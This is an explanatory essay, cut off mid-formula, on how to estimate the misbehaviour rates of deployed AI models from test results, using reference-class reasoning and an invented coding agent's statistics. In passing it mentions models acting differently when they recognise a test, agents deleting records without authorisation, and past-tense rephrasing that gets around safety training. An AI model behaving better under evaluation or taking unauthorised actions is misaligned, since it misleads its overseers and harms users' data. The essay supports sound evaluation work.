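# From test results to deployed AI models: reference classes and distribution shift

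## The problem of predicting deployment from tests

Before a company releases an AI model, its staff test it, and outside evaluators often do too. They give the model questions, conversations and tasks, record what it does, and count how often it does something they don't want. The evaluation suite is the full set of these tests and their results. Deployment is the use of the model after release, by real users or on real systems. Developers rely on the suite to decide whether to release the model, for which uses and with what restrictions, so the counts matter mainly as evidence of how the model will behave in deployment.

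Test results are a limited guide to deployment because evaluators observe behaviour in situations they chose themselves, but want to predict it in situations that users will choose. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a book on statistics, states, "A benchmark score is not a deployment estimand." A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method, and an estimand is the quantity someone wants to estimate. A score of 92% describes performance on the benchmark's tasks, and applying it to users' tasks requires a further argument. The book adds that users adapt to a system once they have it. They find out what the model is good at and bring it more of that work, so releasing the model changes what the developer was trying to predict.

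Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give three reasons why a developer (OpenAI, in their case) can learn little from ordinary safety tests about how often a model will misbehave in use. Test suites may be too narrow, evaluators often pick prompts because they are likely to cause a failure, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. Choosing difficult prompts is sensible when the aim is to find faults, but it means that the failure rate in a suite can be far above the rate in ordinary use as easily as below it.

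Distribution shift is a difference between testing and deployment, either in the situations that arise or in how the model behaves in them. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, describe an early case from a handwriting-recognition competition at NIST, the US standards agency. Census workers wrote the training examples, and high-school students wrote the official test examples. Systems whose error was correctly measured at less than 1% on held-out samples of the census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students' writing.

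### Reference classes and direct inference

The English logician John Venn illustrated the underlying difficulty in the nineteenth century with an imaginary man called John Smith. Suppose that 98 in 100 men aged 30 live another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. John Smith belongs to all three groups, and each gives a different estimate of how likely he is to live another year.

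A reference class is a group of observed cases whose frequency someone uses to predict a new case. Direct inference is the step from the frequency in that class to a probability for one of its members. If 98 in 100 men in a group live another year and Smith belongs to that group, his probability of living another year is 0.98. The step looks equally good for each of the three groups, but it gives 0.98, 0.90 or 0.20 depending on the group. All three frequencies can be true of their groups at once, so they conflict only when someone uses them to give Smith a single probability. Venn's explanation was that each thing has an indefinite number of properties, and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes.

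Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, wrote in 1949 that to find a probability for a single future event "we must first incorporate the event into a suitable reference class", and that different classes will give different probabilities. The answer therefore depends on which class counts as suitable. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that accounts of probability that don't define it as frequency face versions of the same problem.

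### An invented coding agent

The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer has built a coding agent, a model that can run commands and edit files for a user. Evaluators test it for violations, which are actions the user did not authorise, such as deleting records without being asked. A run is one attempt at one task.

| Kind of test | Runs | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
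| Chat without tools | 8,000 | 8 | 0.1% |
| Short tool tasks | 1,800 | 18 | 1% |
| Long tool tasks, other than on a production database | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Long tool tasks on a production database | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A customer wants to use the agent for long tasks on a production database, the live database that a business runs on. This is the target case, the deployed use in which the evaluators have to predict the agent's behaviour. It belongs to at least four reference classes, each contained in the one before.

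| Reference class | Violations in runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 34 in 10,010 | 0.34% |
| All tool tasks | 26 in 2,010 | 1.3% |
| All long tool tasks | 8 in 210 | 3.8% |
| Long tool tasks on a production database | 0 in 10 | 0% |

The rate rises elevenfold as the reference class gets closer to the target case, then drops to zero. All four figures are correct, so a developer who wanted a reassuring number for a release document could report the first or the last.

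### The deployment rate as a sum

A formula helps to locate what can go wrong. Divide deployment into kinds of situation. Let *w* be the share of use that falls into a given situation, and *r* the rate of the behaviour in that situation. The deployment rate *R* is then the sum over all situations:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

The 0.34% for all tests is a weighted sum of the same form, but its weights are shares of the tests rather than shares of use: 80% chat, 18% short tool tasks, 2% long tool tasks and 0.1% database tasks. These shares reflect what the evaluators had the time and money to run.

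Write *v* for a situation's share of the tests, *f* for the frequency of violations that the evaluators counted there, and *t* for the frequency they would have found in the same tests with unlimited runs. The gap between the overall test rate and the deployment rate then splits exactly into three parts, each summed over situations:

Σ*vf* − Σ*wr* = Σ(*v* − *w*)*r* + Σ*v*(*t* − *r*) + Σ*v*(*f* − *t*)

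On the right-hand side, the (*v* − *w*) term is the error from a changed mix of situations, the (*t* − *r*) term is the error from changed behaviour within a situation, and the (*f* − *t*) term is the error from running too few tests.

Covariate shift occurs when the mix of situations changes but the model behaves in each situation as it did in testing. This alone can ruin a forecast. If half of real use turned out to be chat and half ordinary long tool tasks, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 4%, or about 2%, which is six times the 0.34% for the suite. Venn noticed the same problem in insurance. A table of deaths among Englishmen abroad reflects a fixed share of consumptives among them, so it becomes inaccurate when consumptives start applying for insurance in a different proportion. In principle, the remedy is to keep the rate for each situation and replace the test weights with the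 real ones.

Reweighting the test situations does not correct for changes in a model's behaviour within a situation. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) isolates this kind of error by keeping the distribution of tasks fixed and changing only the inference configuration, the set-up by which the model turns an input into an output. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to attach a reliability guarantee to a model's answers. If the distribution of the model's scores differs between the old set-up and the new one, a guarantee that held in testing may not hold in use. Testing under the deployment set-up still works if that set-up is known and does not change. For the coding agent, an equivalent change would be a developer rewriting the standing instructions or connecting a new tool after testing. Evaluation awareness, where a model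 behaves well because it recognises a test, causes the same kind of error.

The two kinds of shift can be measured separately. Williams and colleagues forecast misbehaviour by having an unreleased model continue real past conversations, then compared the errors caused by using older conversations with those caused by imperfectly copying the production environment. The environment contributed more to their largest forecasting errors. This result comes from one company's chat product, but it is evidence against treating every mismatch between tests and use as a problem with the choice of test prompts.

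The line between the two kinds of shift also depends on how finely one divides the situations. Thomas and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on dated material. As the material got more recent, the same models scored lower at predicting which papers a scientific article cites, but higher on questions about news stories. If "predict a citation" is one situation, the success rate within it changed, but if each publication year is a separate situation, the rates may have stayed the same while the mix of years changed. The data don't determine which description to use, so the reference class problem returns when someone lists the situations.

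Test results become less predictive as they get older. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, Thomas and colleagues found that the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled as the evaluation data went from one month old to twelve. These scores measure correct answers, and it's an open question whether the rate of unauthorised actions changes nearly as fast.

A coverage gap is a kind of situation that occurs in deployment but has few or no tests, so *w* is well above zero and *v* is close to zero. Violations in such a situation barely change the overall test rate. If the agent had committed a violation in all ten of its database runs, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.34% to 0.44%. Correcting the weights reveals the gap but doesn't supply the missing tests. For the target case, all the weight falls on database tasks, so the sum reduces to a single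 term, which the evaluators must estimate from only ten runs.

### What ten clean runs can rule out

Sampling error is the difference between the frequency observed in a finite number of runs and the true rate behind it. The true rate can be well above 0% even when a small test finds no violations, although such results are usually reported as 0%. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in ten runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.26, and higher when *p* is lower. Zero violations in ten runs is therefore compatible, at 95% one-sided confidence, with any true rate up to about 26%.

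Doctors have a shortcut for this. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) told surgeons who had seen no complications in *n* cases to take 3/*n* as the upper limit on the complication rate, provided that *n* is above 30. For ten runs the shortcut gives 30%, which is too high, so the exact formula is better. They took the rule from the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* They advised surgeons to look at the upper limit instead of treating zero complications as proof of safety.

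Even the 26% limit is too low if the runs resemble one another. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, state the 3/*n* rule for independent trials, and the exact calculation also assumes independence. Ten attempts at one instruction on one copy of one database might amount to only two or three independent trials, which would make the limit far higher.

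So the zero violations in the ten database runs don't conflict with the other rates in the table. An agent with a true violation rate of 3.8% would get through ten runs without a violation 68% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.34% would do so 97% of the time, so the database runs do little to distinguish the two rates. The evaluators would need 78 clean runs to push the upper limit below 3.8%, and 299 to push it below 1%. The 8,000 chat runs narrow the chat rate to between roughly 0.04% and 0.2%, but the customer with the database didn't ask about chat.

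### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general finding that performance on pre-deployment tests "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and it covers evidence up to December 2025.

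They attribute part of the gap to bad measurement. Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because a model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. The sum above has no term for this and assumes that evaluators count the right thing.

A second problem is that models with similar scores can behave differently. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were about the same as those of more reliable models. A fixed adjustment to a score therefore can't reliably predict deployment behaviour, because models with the same score can have different error rates.

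The last limit is that test designers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. For example, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training.

The direction of the gap also varies. Tests tend to overstate how useful a system will be in practice, where tasks are messier. They can also understate danger. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous capability might go unnoticed before release. "Does not reliably predict" fairly describes testing in general, but the evaluators of the coding agent cannot use it to correct the 0.34% or any of the other three figures.

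They still have to give the customer a number for the database, and there are three main ways to get one. They can follow the narrowest-class rule and use only the tests most like the target case, as long as there are enough of them. They can take the total-evidence approach and use everything known that bears on the case, weighted by relevance, so that the 200 long tool runs might count for a good deal and the 8,000 chats for very little. Or they can list the differences between the tests and the live database, estimate how much each one matters, and correct the test rate for it.

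## Relying on the most similar tests

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class for which one has reliable statistics, as the philosopher Thorn explains in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*. For example, someone with reliable figures for how many dogs have fleas and how many dachshunds do should use the dachshund figure to judge whether the neighbour's dachshund has fleas. Almost all later accounts of direct inference keep some form of this advice, but they disagree about how reliable the figures must be and what to do when they aren't reliable enough.

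Reichenbach's proviso that the statistics be reliable rules out the narrowest class for the coding agent, the ten database runs. Their observed rate is 0%, but ten clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, and few people would call that reliable. So the evaluators use the next narrowest class, the 210 long tool runs, and give the customer 3.8%. The proviso doesn't specify how many runs are enough, though, so with 50 database runs, two careful evaluators could both follow it and report different classes.

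### Homogeneous classes

Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, recommended the broadest class that is homogeneous, meaning that no further relevant feature divides it into groups with different rates. Thorn points out that this rule mostly agrees with Reichenbach's, although it sounds like the opposite. If the figures for a smaller group differ from those for the whole class, the class isn't homogeneous, so Salmon's rule also requires using the smaller group.

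The class of all tool tasks fails this requirement. Its 2,010 runs contain 26 violations, eight of them in the 210 long runs. If violations fell at random across all the runs, eight or more would land in the long ones less than 0.5% of the time. Length evidently matters, so the evaluators should separate long tasks from short ones.

The same check gives no reason to treat the database runs as a separate class, since ten clean runs are unsurprising at the 3.8% rate for long tasks. So Salmon's rule also leads to 3.8%, but only because the evaluators haven't found a difference. If the database rate were three times as high, all ten runs could easily still have been clean.

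### Kyburg's comparison of intervals

Henry Kyburg, who worked in both philosophy and computer science, wanted rules precise enough for a machine to apply to a database of statistics. *Evidential Probability* (Kyburg 1991) offers a set of them. The central rule replaces the judgement about reliability with a comparison of intervals, each representing what is known about the rate in one class. A narrower class overrides a broader one unless the narrower class's interval contains the whole of the broader class's interval. In that case the two don't conflict, and one uses the broader class's interval because it is more precise.

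Thorn illustrates this with university degrees. Suppose that 25% of Californians have a degree and that the figure for southern Californians is between 10% and 40%. The vague southern figure doesn't contradict the precise one for the state, so Kyburg's rule permits using 25% as the probability that a particular southern Californian has a degree.

The coding agent had 0 violations in 10 database runs, which gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0 to 31%. (The earlier limit of 26% was one-sided, which puts the whole 5% allowance for error at the top.) For long tasks, with 8 violations in 210 runs, the interval is about 2% to 7%. The database interval contains this range, so the evaluators keep 2% to 7% for the customer. They can't use the even narrower interval for all tool tasks, about 0.8% to 1.9%, because most of it lies below the interval for long tasks.

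The rule responds faster to bad results than to good ones, which is useful when the worry is that an agent will destroy records. Two violations in the ten database runs would have given an interval of 2.5% to 56%. This would not have contained the interval for long tasks, so the evaluators would have switched to the database runs immediately. With no violations, they would have needed about 60 database runs before switching.

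But this rule can mislead when applied to test suites. Suppose the evaluators had run only the 8,000 chats and the ten database tasks. Together these contain 8 violations in 8,010 runs, or 0.1%, with a narrow interval. The interval for the database tasks alone is wide and contains the narrow one, so applying Kyburg's comparison mechanically would lead us to estimate the customer's violation rate at 0.1%, a figure that comes almost entirely from cha​ts.

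Thorn discusses a case with the same structure. At least 90% of birds can fly, and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises, so at least nine in eleven members of the class "birds or sea tortoises" can fly. Someone with no statistics on flying tortoises could then conclude that Herman, a sea tortoise, can probably fly. Kyburg replied that this class is not projectable, which roughly means that one may not generalise from it. As Thorn objects, Kyburg gave no criterion for telling which classes are projectable.

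Even vague knowledge can be a reason to raise or lower an estimate, and Kyburg's comparison doesn't account for this. In another of Thorn's examples, 51% of all the balls in a company's urns are red. One ball comes from an urn of 100, and an inspection shows that 49 balls in that urn are white, so at most 51 can be red. Kyburg's rule still gives the ball a 51% chance of being red, because the urn's possible range, 0 to 51%, includes the overall figure of 51%. That is too high, since the urn's share of red balls cannot be above average and could easily be below it.

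To fix this, Thorn allows the broad figure only when we know no more about the smaller group, or about the rest of the class, than we would if the group were an arbitrary one of the same size from that class. This rules out the inference about Herman, because we know that the rest of the class consists of birds, and it rules out the chat figure for the same reason.

Kyburg's rule also gives no weight to the ten clean database runs, although they are weak evidence that the database rate is below 3.8%. This is hard to reconcile with the purpose of his theory. Kyburg and Teng (2009) write in *Evidential Probability* that the probability of a specific event should be "determined by everything we know" about it. Partial pooling, which belongs to the total-evidence approach, would give the ten runs a small weight.

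### Why a more specific class forecasts better

Preferring the closest tests seems obvious, but there is also a proof that it helps when the rates are known. Count a violation as 1 and its absence as 0, and score a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome. A forecaster who must give the same number for every case in a group does best by giving the group's rate *R*, and the expected squared error is then *R*(1 − *R*). Now split the group by some further feature into subgroups with shares *w* and known rates *r*, and forecast each subgroup's own rate. The new expected error is

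Σ*wr*(1 − *r*) = *R*(1 − *R*) − Σ*w*(*r* − *R*)²

The last term is a sum of squares, so the error either falls or stays the same. It stays the same only if every subgroup has the same rate, the condition Salmon calls homogeneity. The general result is E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] ≤ Var(*Y*), which means that the variance of an outcome *Y* within groups that share a feature *X* is, on average, no larger than its overall variance.

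Suppose two kinds of task are equally common and have violation rates of 10% and 50%. A forecaster who ignores the difference predicts 30% every time and has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster who uses the separate rates has an expected squared error of 0.09 on the first kind and 0.25 on the second, which averages to 0.17. The reduction of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point distance between each rate and the 30% average.

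When a behaviour is rare, splitting the tasks into groups reduces the forecast error only slightly. If the behaviour occurs in 1% of short tool tasks and 4% of long ones, with equal numbers of each, forecasting the two groups separately only reduces the error from 0.0244 to 0.0242, because almost all of it comes from not knowing which run will go wrong. But a customer who runs only long tasks gets a forecast of 4% instead of 2.5%, which is an important difference for them even though the average error barely changes.

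Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, proves a more general version that holds for every proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring forecasts under which people expect to do best by reporting the probability they actually hold. He compares policies that give the same probability to any two cases the forecaster can't tell apart. Among these, no policy has a better total score, within any class or overall, than using the known frequency in the most specific class available.

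The theorem doesn't cover linear scoring, which penalises a forecast by its plain distance from the outcome. Thorn grants that linear scoring has some initial appeal, but it would serve the evaluators badly. Violations happen in fewer than half of long tool tasks, so the best-scoring forecast for those tasks would be 0%.

A more serious restriction is that the proof assumes known rates. The evaluators have only estimates, and in a small class the sampling error can outweigh what they gain from similarity. Thorn's way round this is to work out the expected rate for the narrow class from the broad one. He imagines a company of 100 soldiers, 25 of them non-commissioned officers. Its command unit has ten members, of whom either two or three are non-commissioned officers, and nobody knows which. Thorn counts how many groups of ten soldiers fit each description and treats the command unit as an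 arbitrary one of them. By that count the chance of two is about 53% and the chance of three about 47%, so the expected share is 24.7%, close to the company's 25%. (Thorn prints 51.5%, 48.5% and 24.85%, which seems to be a small slip in the arithmetic.)

If the evaluators treated the database tasks as an arbitrary group of long tool tasks, the same method would give an expected rate close to 3.8%. This gives an argument for Reichenbach's fallback, but the assumption is hard to accept here. The customer asked specifically about databases because mistakes there are serious and hard to undo, and the agent may well act differently when working with databases.

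### Similar inputs and the generality problem

Philosophers of knowledge face the same choice when they ask whether a belief is justified. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. But the process that produced a belief belongs to many kinds at once. For example, someone may believe that a photograph shows a dog because a program labelled it "dog". That person is trusting a computer, trusting that program, and trusting that program about a sharp photograph taken in daylight, and these three kinds of process have different success rates. The generality problem is the difficulty of saying which kind must be reliable for the belief to be justified.

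Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, considers people who simply believe what an AI system tells them. He argues that almost every machine-learning system is unreliable when measured over all possible inputs. Most possible images are meaningless noise, and the systems can fail on realistic images too. He cites a study by Alcorn and colleagues of a program that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified them in 97% of possible poses, labelling an overturned school bus a snowplow, for example. Yet people surely learn things from such systems when they use them on familiar material. Buijsman concludes that a system's reliability should be measured over a limited range of inputs around the actual one.

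Buijsman rejects trying to get the same result by defining the process more finely. If every feature that affects success can define a new kind of process, we can keep dividing processes until one kind contains only correct answers and another only mistakes. For example, someone who multiplies by adding gets the right answer for 2 × 2. We could define "adding in order to multiply 2 by 2" as a separate process and call it perfectly reliable, but we would learn nothing about the person's arithmetic.

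So he keeps the process broad and restricts the cases. They should be plausible variations on the actual input and involve similar content, including cases where the system should have given that output but didn't. The range has to be reasonably large, and nobody may choose it by looking at where the system succeeds. In one of his examples, software that guesses gender from photographs was about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the group with the worst results. A user who gives it a Black woman's photograph should care about its accuracy on similar faces rather than its accuracy on white men.

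Buijsman writes about justified belief, but his argument also applies to an agent's conduct. For the customer's tasks, the relevant range would include other live databases, other wordings of the request and other kinds of record, but not chat. The restriction to similar content suggests counting unauthorised deletions separately from minor violations such as creating an extra file. His argument is a good reason to look at cases similar to the target case, but Buijsman doesn't provide a measure of similarity for cases like this. The evaluators still have to decide whether a long task on a test copy of a database is similar enough.

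### One-case classes and tailored classes

Taken literally, a preference for narrow classes leads to absurdity, because the narrowest class containing the customer's next run is that run alone, and its violation rate will turn out to be either 0% or 100%. Each version of the rule avoids this problem. Reichenbach's proviso excludes classes with no statistics. On Kyburg's approach, the rate for a one-case class is known in advance only to lie between 0 and 100%, and since that interval contains every other, it overrides none of them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues more generally that a finite amount of data gives access only to averages over sufficiently large groups, never to the probability of an individual case. The evaluators can therefore give the customer a rate for tasks like theirs, but not the probability of a violation on a particular run.

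People can also draw a class to suit a conclusion. For example, they could group the customer's next run with the 202 long tool runs that had no violation. This class is narrower than the class of long tool tasks, it contains the target case, and at most one of its 203 members can have a violation. Thorn gives a similar example, the class of the dachshund Flint and all dachshunds that die before the age of twelve. He rejects such classes because direct inference assumes that, as far as one can tell, the target case is no different from the other members. Here we know that the other 202 runs were clean, but not whether the next one will be.

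This answer works when the developer manipulates how the class is defined. It helps less against a developer who tries twenty ordinary features, finds that the agent committed no violations in tasks involving Python files, and reports that class because the customer happens to use Python, since nothing about the class itself is suspicious. To prevent this, the evaluators should choose their classes before they see the results, in line with Buijsman's requirement that nobody select the range based on success.

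### Choosing the relevant features

Someone must also decide which similarities matter. The customer's task resembles some tests in length, others in the tools involved, and others in how much damage a mistake could do. Salmon's requirement partly answers this by treating a feature as relevant if the rate changes with it. The evaluators can check this, as they did for length, for any feature with enough runs to compare.

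However, the evaluators soon have too few runs in each class. Five yes-or-no features divide the long tool tasks into 32 classes with between six and seven runs each on average, and ten features divide them into 1,024 classes, most of them empty. The data are then too sparse to show which features matter, so the evaluators have to rely on what they know about how the agent works. If the examples that trained the agent to ask for confirmation mentioned production systems, the word "production" in a prompt could matter more than the length of the task. Choosing features this way is reasonable, but two teams with the same test results can arrive at different numbers if they have different theories of the agent.

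### When two classes overlap

The objection that has most troubled the rule's defenders is about classes that overlap without either containing the other. Suppose the evaluators run two further sets of tests. In the first, they write database tasks themselves, and the agent commits violations in 2% of runs. In the second, real customers set the tasks, none of which involves a database, and the rate is 6%. The target case is a real customer's database task, which the first set matches only in the type of task and the second only in the type of user. Neither set is narrower than the other, and nobody has tested the agent on real customers' database tasks.

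Reichenbach thought no inference was possible here without more data about the overlap. Thorn reports in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that Kyburg and Teng would use the interval between the two rates, 2% to 6%. But Thorn notes that the two rates put no limit on the rate in the overlap unless one of them is 0 or 100%. For example, real customers may give vague instructions that do little harm in ordinary files but a lot of harm in a database.

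Thorn proposes a formula that gives a single number. Pair every case in one class with every case in the other, and keep only the pairs that agree, meaning that both cases are violations or neither is. The target case paired with itself must be one of these agreeing pairs. If the two rates are *a* and *b*, the share of agreeing pairs that are violations is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

Thorn regards the agreeing pairs as a more specific class than either of the original two, so the usual rule of preferring the more specific class favours their rate. In his example, 60% of people in south-facing flats and 40% of people on the third floor own a car. Robert belongs to both groups, and the formula gives a 50% chance that he owns a car. If the rates are 60% and 70%, it gives 78%, which is higher than either because belonging to each group is separate evidence that he owns one.

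A referee for the paper noticed that counting the second class twice, using triples instead of pairs, gives an even more specific class and a different answer. With rates of 75% and 25%, pairs give 50% and triples give 25%. Thorn can restore his answer only by limiting the length of such combinations, and he admits that he has no direct and compelling argument for a limit.

The formula has a worse problem for the coding agent, where it combines rates of 2% and 6% into 0.13%, far below both. This happens because its neutral point is 50%, so any lower rate counts as evidence of safety. Yet both rates are high compared with the 0.34% for the whole suite, and a customer who heard about both sets of tests would have reason to be more worried.

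The philosopher John Pollock's formula also includes an overall rate, and it matches Thorn's when that rate is 50%. Thorn objects that Pollock used the set of all objects as the overall class, which leads to strange results. If half of each class has some property and 1% of all objects do, Pollock's method makes it almost certain that about 99% of the overlap has it. The evaluators could use a more sensible overall class. With the 1.3% rate for all tool tasks, the formula gives 9% for the customer's case, and with the 0.34% rate for all tests it gives 28%. The answer therefore triples depending on which overall class they choose. The formula also in effect assumes that the right task and the right users change the odds of a violation independently, which nobody has checked.

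When estimates range from 0.13% to 28%, Reichenbach's refusal to guess looks sensible. His advice to collect data on the overlap is also practical for AI developers, who can run new tests more easily than an insurer can find new policyholders. If 30 independent runs on real customers' database tasks produced no violations, developers could conclude with 95% one-sided confidence that the violation rate is below about 10%.

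## Weighing all the evidence together

Kyburg's rule gave no weight to the ten clean database runs, and Reichenbach's advice uses the long tool tasks and ignores the short ones. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who treated probability as a branch of logic, objected in 1950 to discarding evidence in this way. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, states Carnap's principle that the probability of a hypothesis should depend on all the relevant evidence a person has. A person may leave out evidence that wouldn't change the probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap counted this requirement as part of the methodology of induction, so it concerns how people should apply probabilities.

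Suppes (1966) gives a simple example in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*. Knowing that Jones is between 50 and 60 years old gives one probability that he will live another fifteen years. Knowing that he is between 55 and 65 gives a lower one. Carnap's answer is that each inference leaves out evidence, because the two facts together show that Jones is between 55 and 60. An evaluator who quotes 0.34% for the customer's database makes the same mistake, because the evaluator also knows that the task is long and uses tools.

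Carnap's requirement sounds like the narrowest-class rule, and Schurz writes that the two principles coincide for a single prediction. But once the evaluators have chosen a class, the narrowest-class rule gives them no use for the other test results or for what they know about the agent's training, all of which still counts under Carnap's requirement.

Suppes was suspicious of the requirement because people can rarely list their total evidence. A friend of Jones couldn't write down everything they knew about him, and weather forecasters manage without such lists. Statisticians sometimes ignore part of their data because using all of it would be too much work. A developer can't list everything its staff know about a coding agent either. This is an objection to demanding a complete list, but it doesn't excuse leaving out a test result that someone knows is relevant.

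### Good's theorem

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why more evidence should be better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells Ayer's example of a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride, and another relative to that fact and many others. If probability is a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis, as Carnap thought, both figures are correct, and it isn't obvious why a gambler should prefer the second.

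The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 by considering how people use probabilities to make decisions. He proved that making a free observation before a decision never lowers a person's expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Schurz illustrates the proof with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 20%. Taking an umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. The umbrella's expected utility is therefore 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so a walker should leave it at home. If the barometer fell, the chance of rain would be 95% and the umbrella's expected utility would be 2.8. If it didn't fall, the chance would be 15% and the walker would still leave the umbrella at home. On these figures, the barometer falls one day in sixteen, so checking it first is worth 2.8/16, or about 0.18, compared with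 0 for not checking.

The general proof has the same structure. For each act *j* and each possible result *k* of the observation, let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the act's expected utility given that result, multiplied by the probability of the result. Someone who looks first can choose the best act for each result, while someone who doesn't look has to choose one act for all of them. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

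The left-hand side can't be smaller, because a person who looks at the result can still choose the same act every time. The two sides are equal when one act is best for every possible result.

Good's proof is about gathering new evidence, whereas Carnap's requirement is about using evidence one already has. Good answered that consulting one's own records is also an observation, so the theorem covers it when doing so uses negligible resources. Torsell finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by L. J. Savage. Schurz adds that the acts can be predictions whose utility is their accuracy score, so the argument also applies to an evaluator who only wants to forecast well.

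The theorem needs several assumptions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls its conclusion "clearly false" without them. The observation has to be free. Reading test results already on file costs almost nothing, but running long database tasks takes money and staff time. The observation also mustn't change the facts that matter to the decision. For example, if the developer trains the agent on the test transcripts, the evaluators will release a different agent from the one they tested. Good also assumed that people learn the result for certain, but Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to uncertain evidence, such as a violation that an automatic grader may have mislabelled.

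For test suites, the most demanding assumption is that people understand what their evidence means. Good's theorem measures the benefit of evidence using the decision-maker's own probabilities, and Schurz assumes that person has estimated them reliably. An evaluator who counts fifty copies of one easy test as fifty separate successes may make a worse decision after looking at them. Good's argument is a strong reason to look at all the results, but evaluators still have to work out how much each should count.

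### Hájek's argument

Carnap's requirement does not remove the reference class problem. Hájek argues that every informative account of probability faces some version of it, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, explains why. If beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, a person may be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as they are 1% sure that it won't. Such a belief is useless as a guide to action. If beliefs also have to fit observed frequencies, someone has to choose which frequencies to use, and that choice raises the reference class problem again.

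The same difficulty affects the view that probability is a propensity, a set-up's tendency to produce an outcome. The coding agent's tendency to commit violations depends on whether the set-up is "the agent", "the agent with tools" or "the agent with tools on a production database".

Hájek proposes taking the probability of *A* given *B* as basic, without assuming that *A* also has a probability on its own. Textbooks usually start from unconditional probabilities and define the probability of *A* given *B* as P(*A* and *B*)/P(*B*). On Hájek's approach, the agent has a 3.8% probability of a violation given a long tool task and a 0.34% probability given a randomly chosen test. These figures don't conflict because they are conditional on different things.

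Hájek accepts that this only settles what the probabilities are. The evaluators must still choose which condition to use for the customer, and Carnap would tell them to use everything they know. But the test suite contains no frequency for tasks that match all of it. Devanesan thinks that in some such cases there is no rational probability to adopt. A doctor may know how each of two drugs works alone, but not whether their effects add up or cancel out in a patient who takes both. Devanesan's view seems too strict for a developer, who has to decide about the customer anyway and will act on some view of the risk, even if nobody writes it down.

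### Partial pooling

Partial pooling turns the total-evidence approach into a calculation. It starts with a prior, which describes what the evaluators believe about the database rate before they look at the database runs. A convenient choice is a beta distribution with two parameters, *a* and *b*, which works as if the evaluators had already seen *a* violations in *a* + *b* runs. After *k* violations in *n* real runs, their estimate is

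(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

This is the beta-binomial formula. For the coding agent, the 200 long tool runs on other systems had a violation rate of 4%, so the evaluators centre the prior there. If they count this evidence as equivalent to 50 database runs, then *a* is 2 and *b* is 48, and the ten clean runs lower the estimate to 2/60, or 3.3%. If they count it as equivalent to only 10, then *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 9.6, and the estimate falls to 0.4/20, or 2.0%.

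| Method | 0 violations in 10 | 2 violations in 10 | 0 violations in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database runs only | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Prior worth 10 runs | 2.0% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Prior worth 50 runs | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.8% |

Treating the 200 real runs as if they were 50 or 10 makes sense because they weren't on production databases. They show fairly well how often the agent commits violations on other long tasks, but much less about how far the database rate might be from that figure, and even two million such runs wouldn't settle that.

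The estimates of 3.3% and 2.0% also differ less than they seem to. With either prior, the evaluators should be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 8%. The weaker prior gives a lower estimate but more uncertainty around it, and the two effects almost cancel at the upper limit. For a customer worried about losing records, that limit probably matters more than either estimate.

### Estimating the weight

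A multilevel model estimates the weight of the prior from the test results. In this model, each kind of task has its own violation rate, and these rates vary around a common average. The less the rates differ, the better results from one kind of task predict the rate for another, and the more weight the prior should have.

With beta distributions there is an exact relation. Let *μ* be the average rate and let *m* be the weight of the prior in runs, which is *a* + *b*. The variance of the true rates between groups is then

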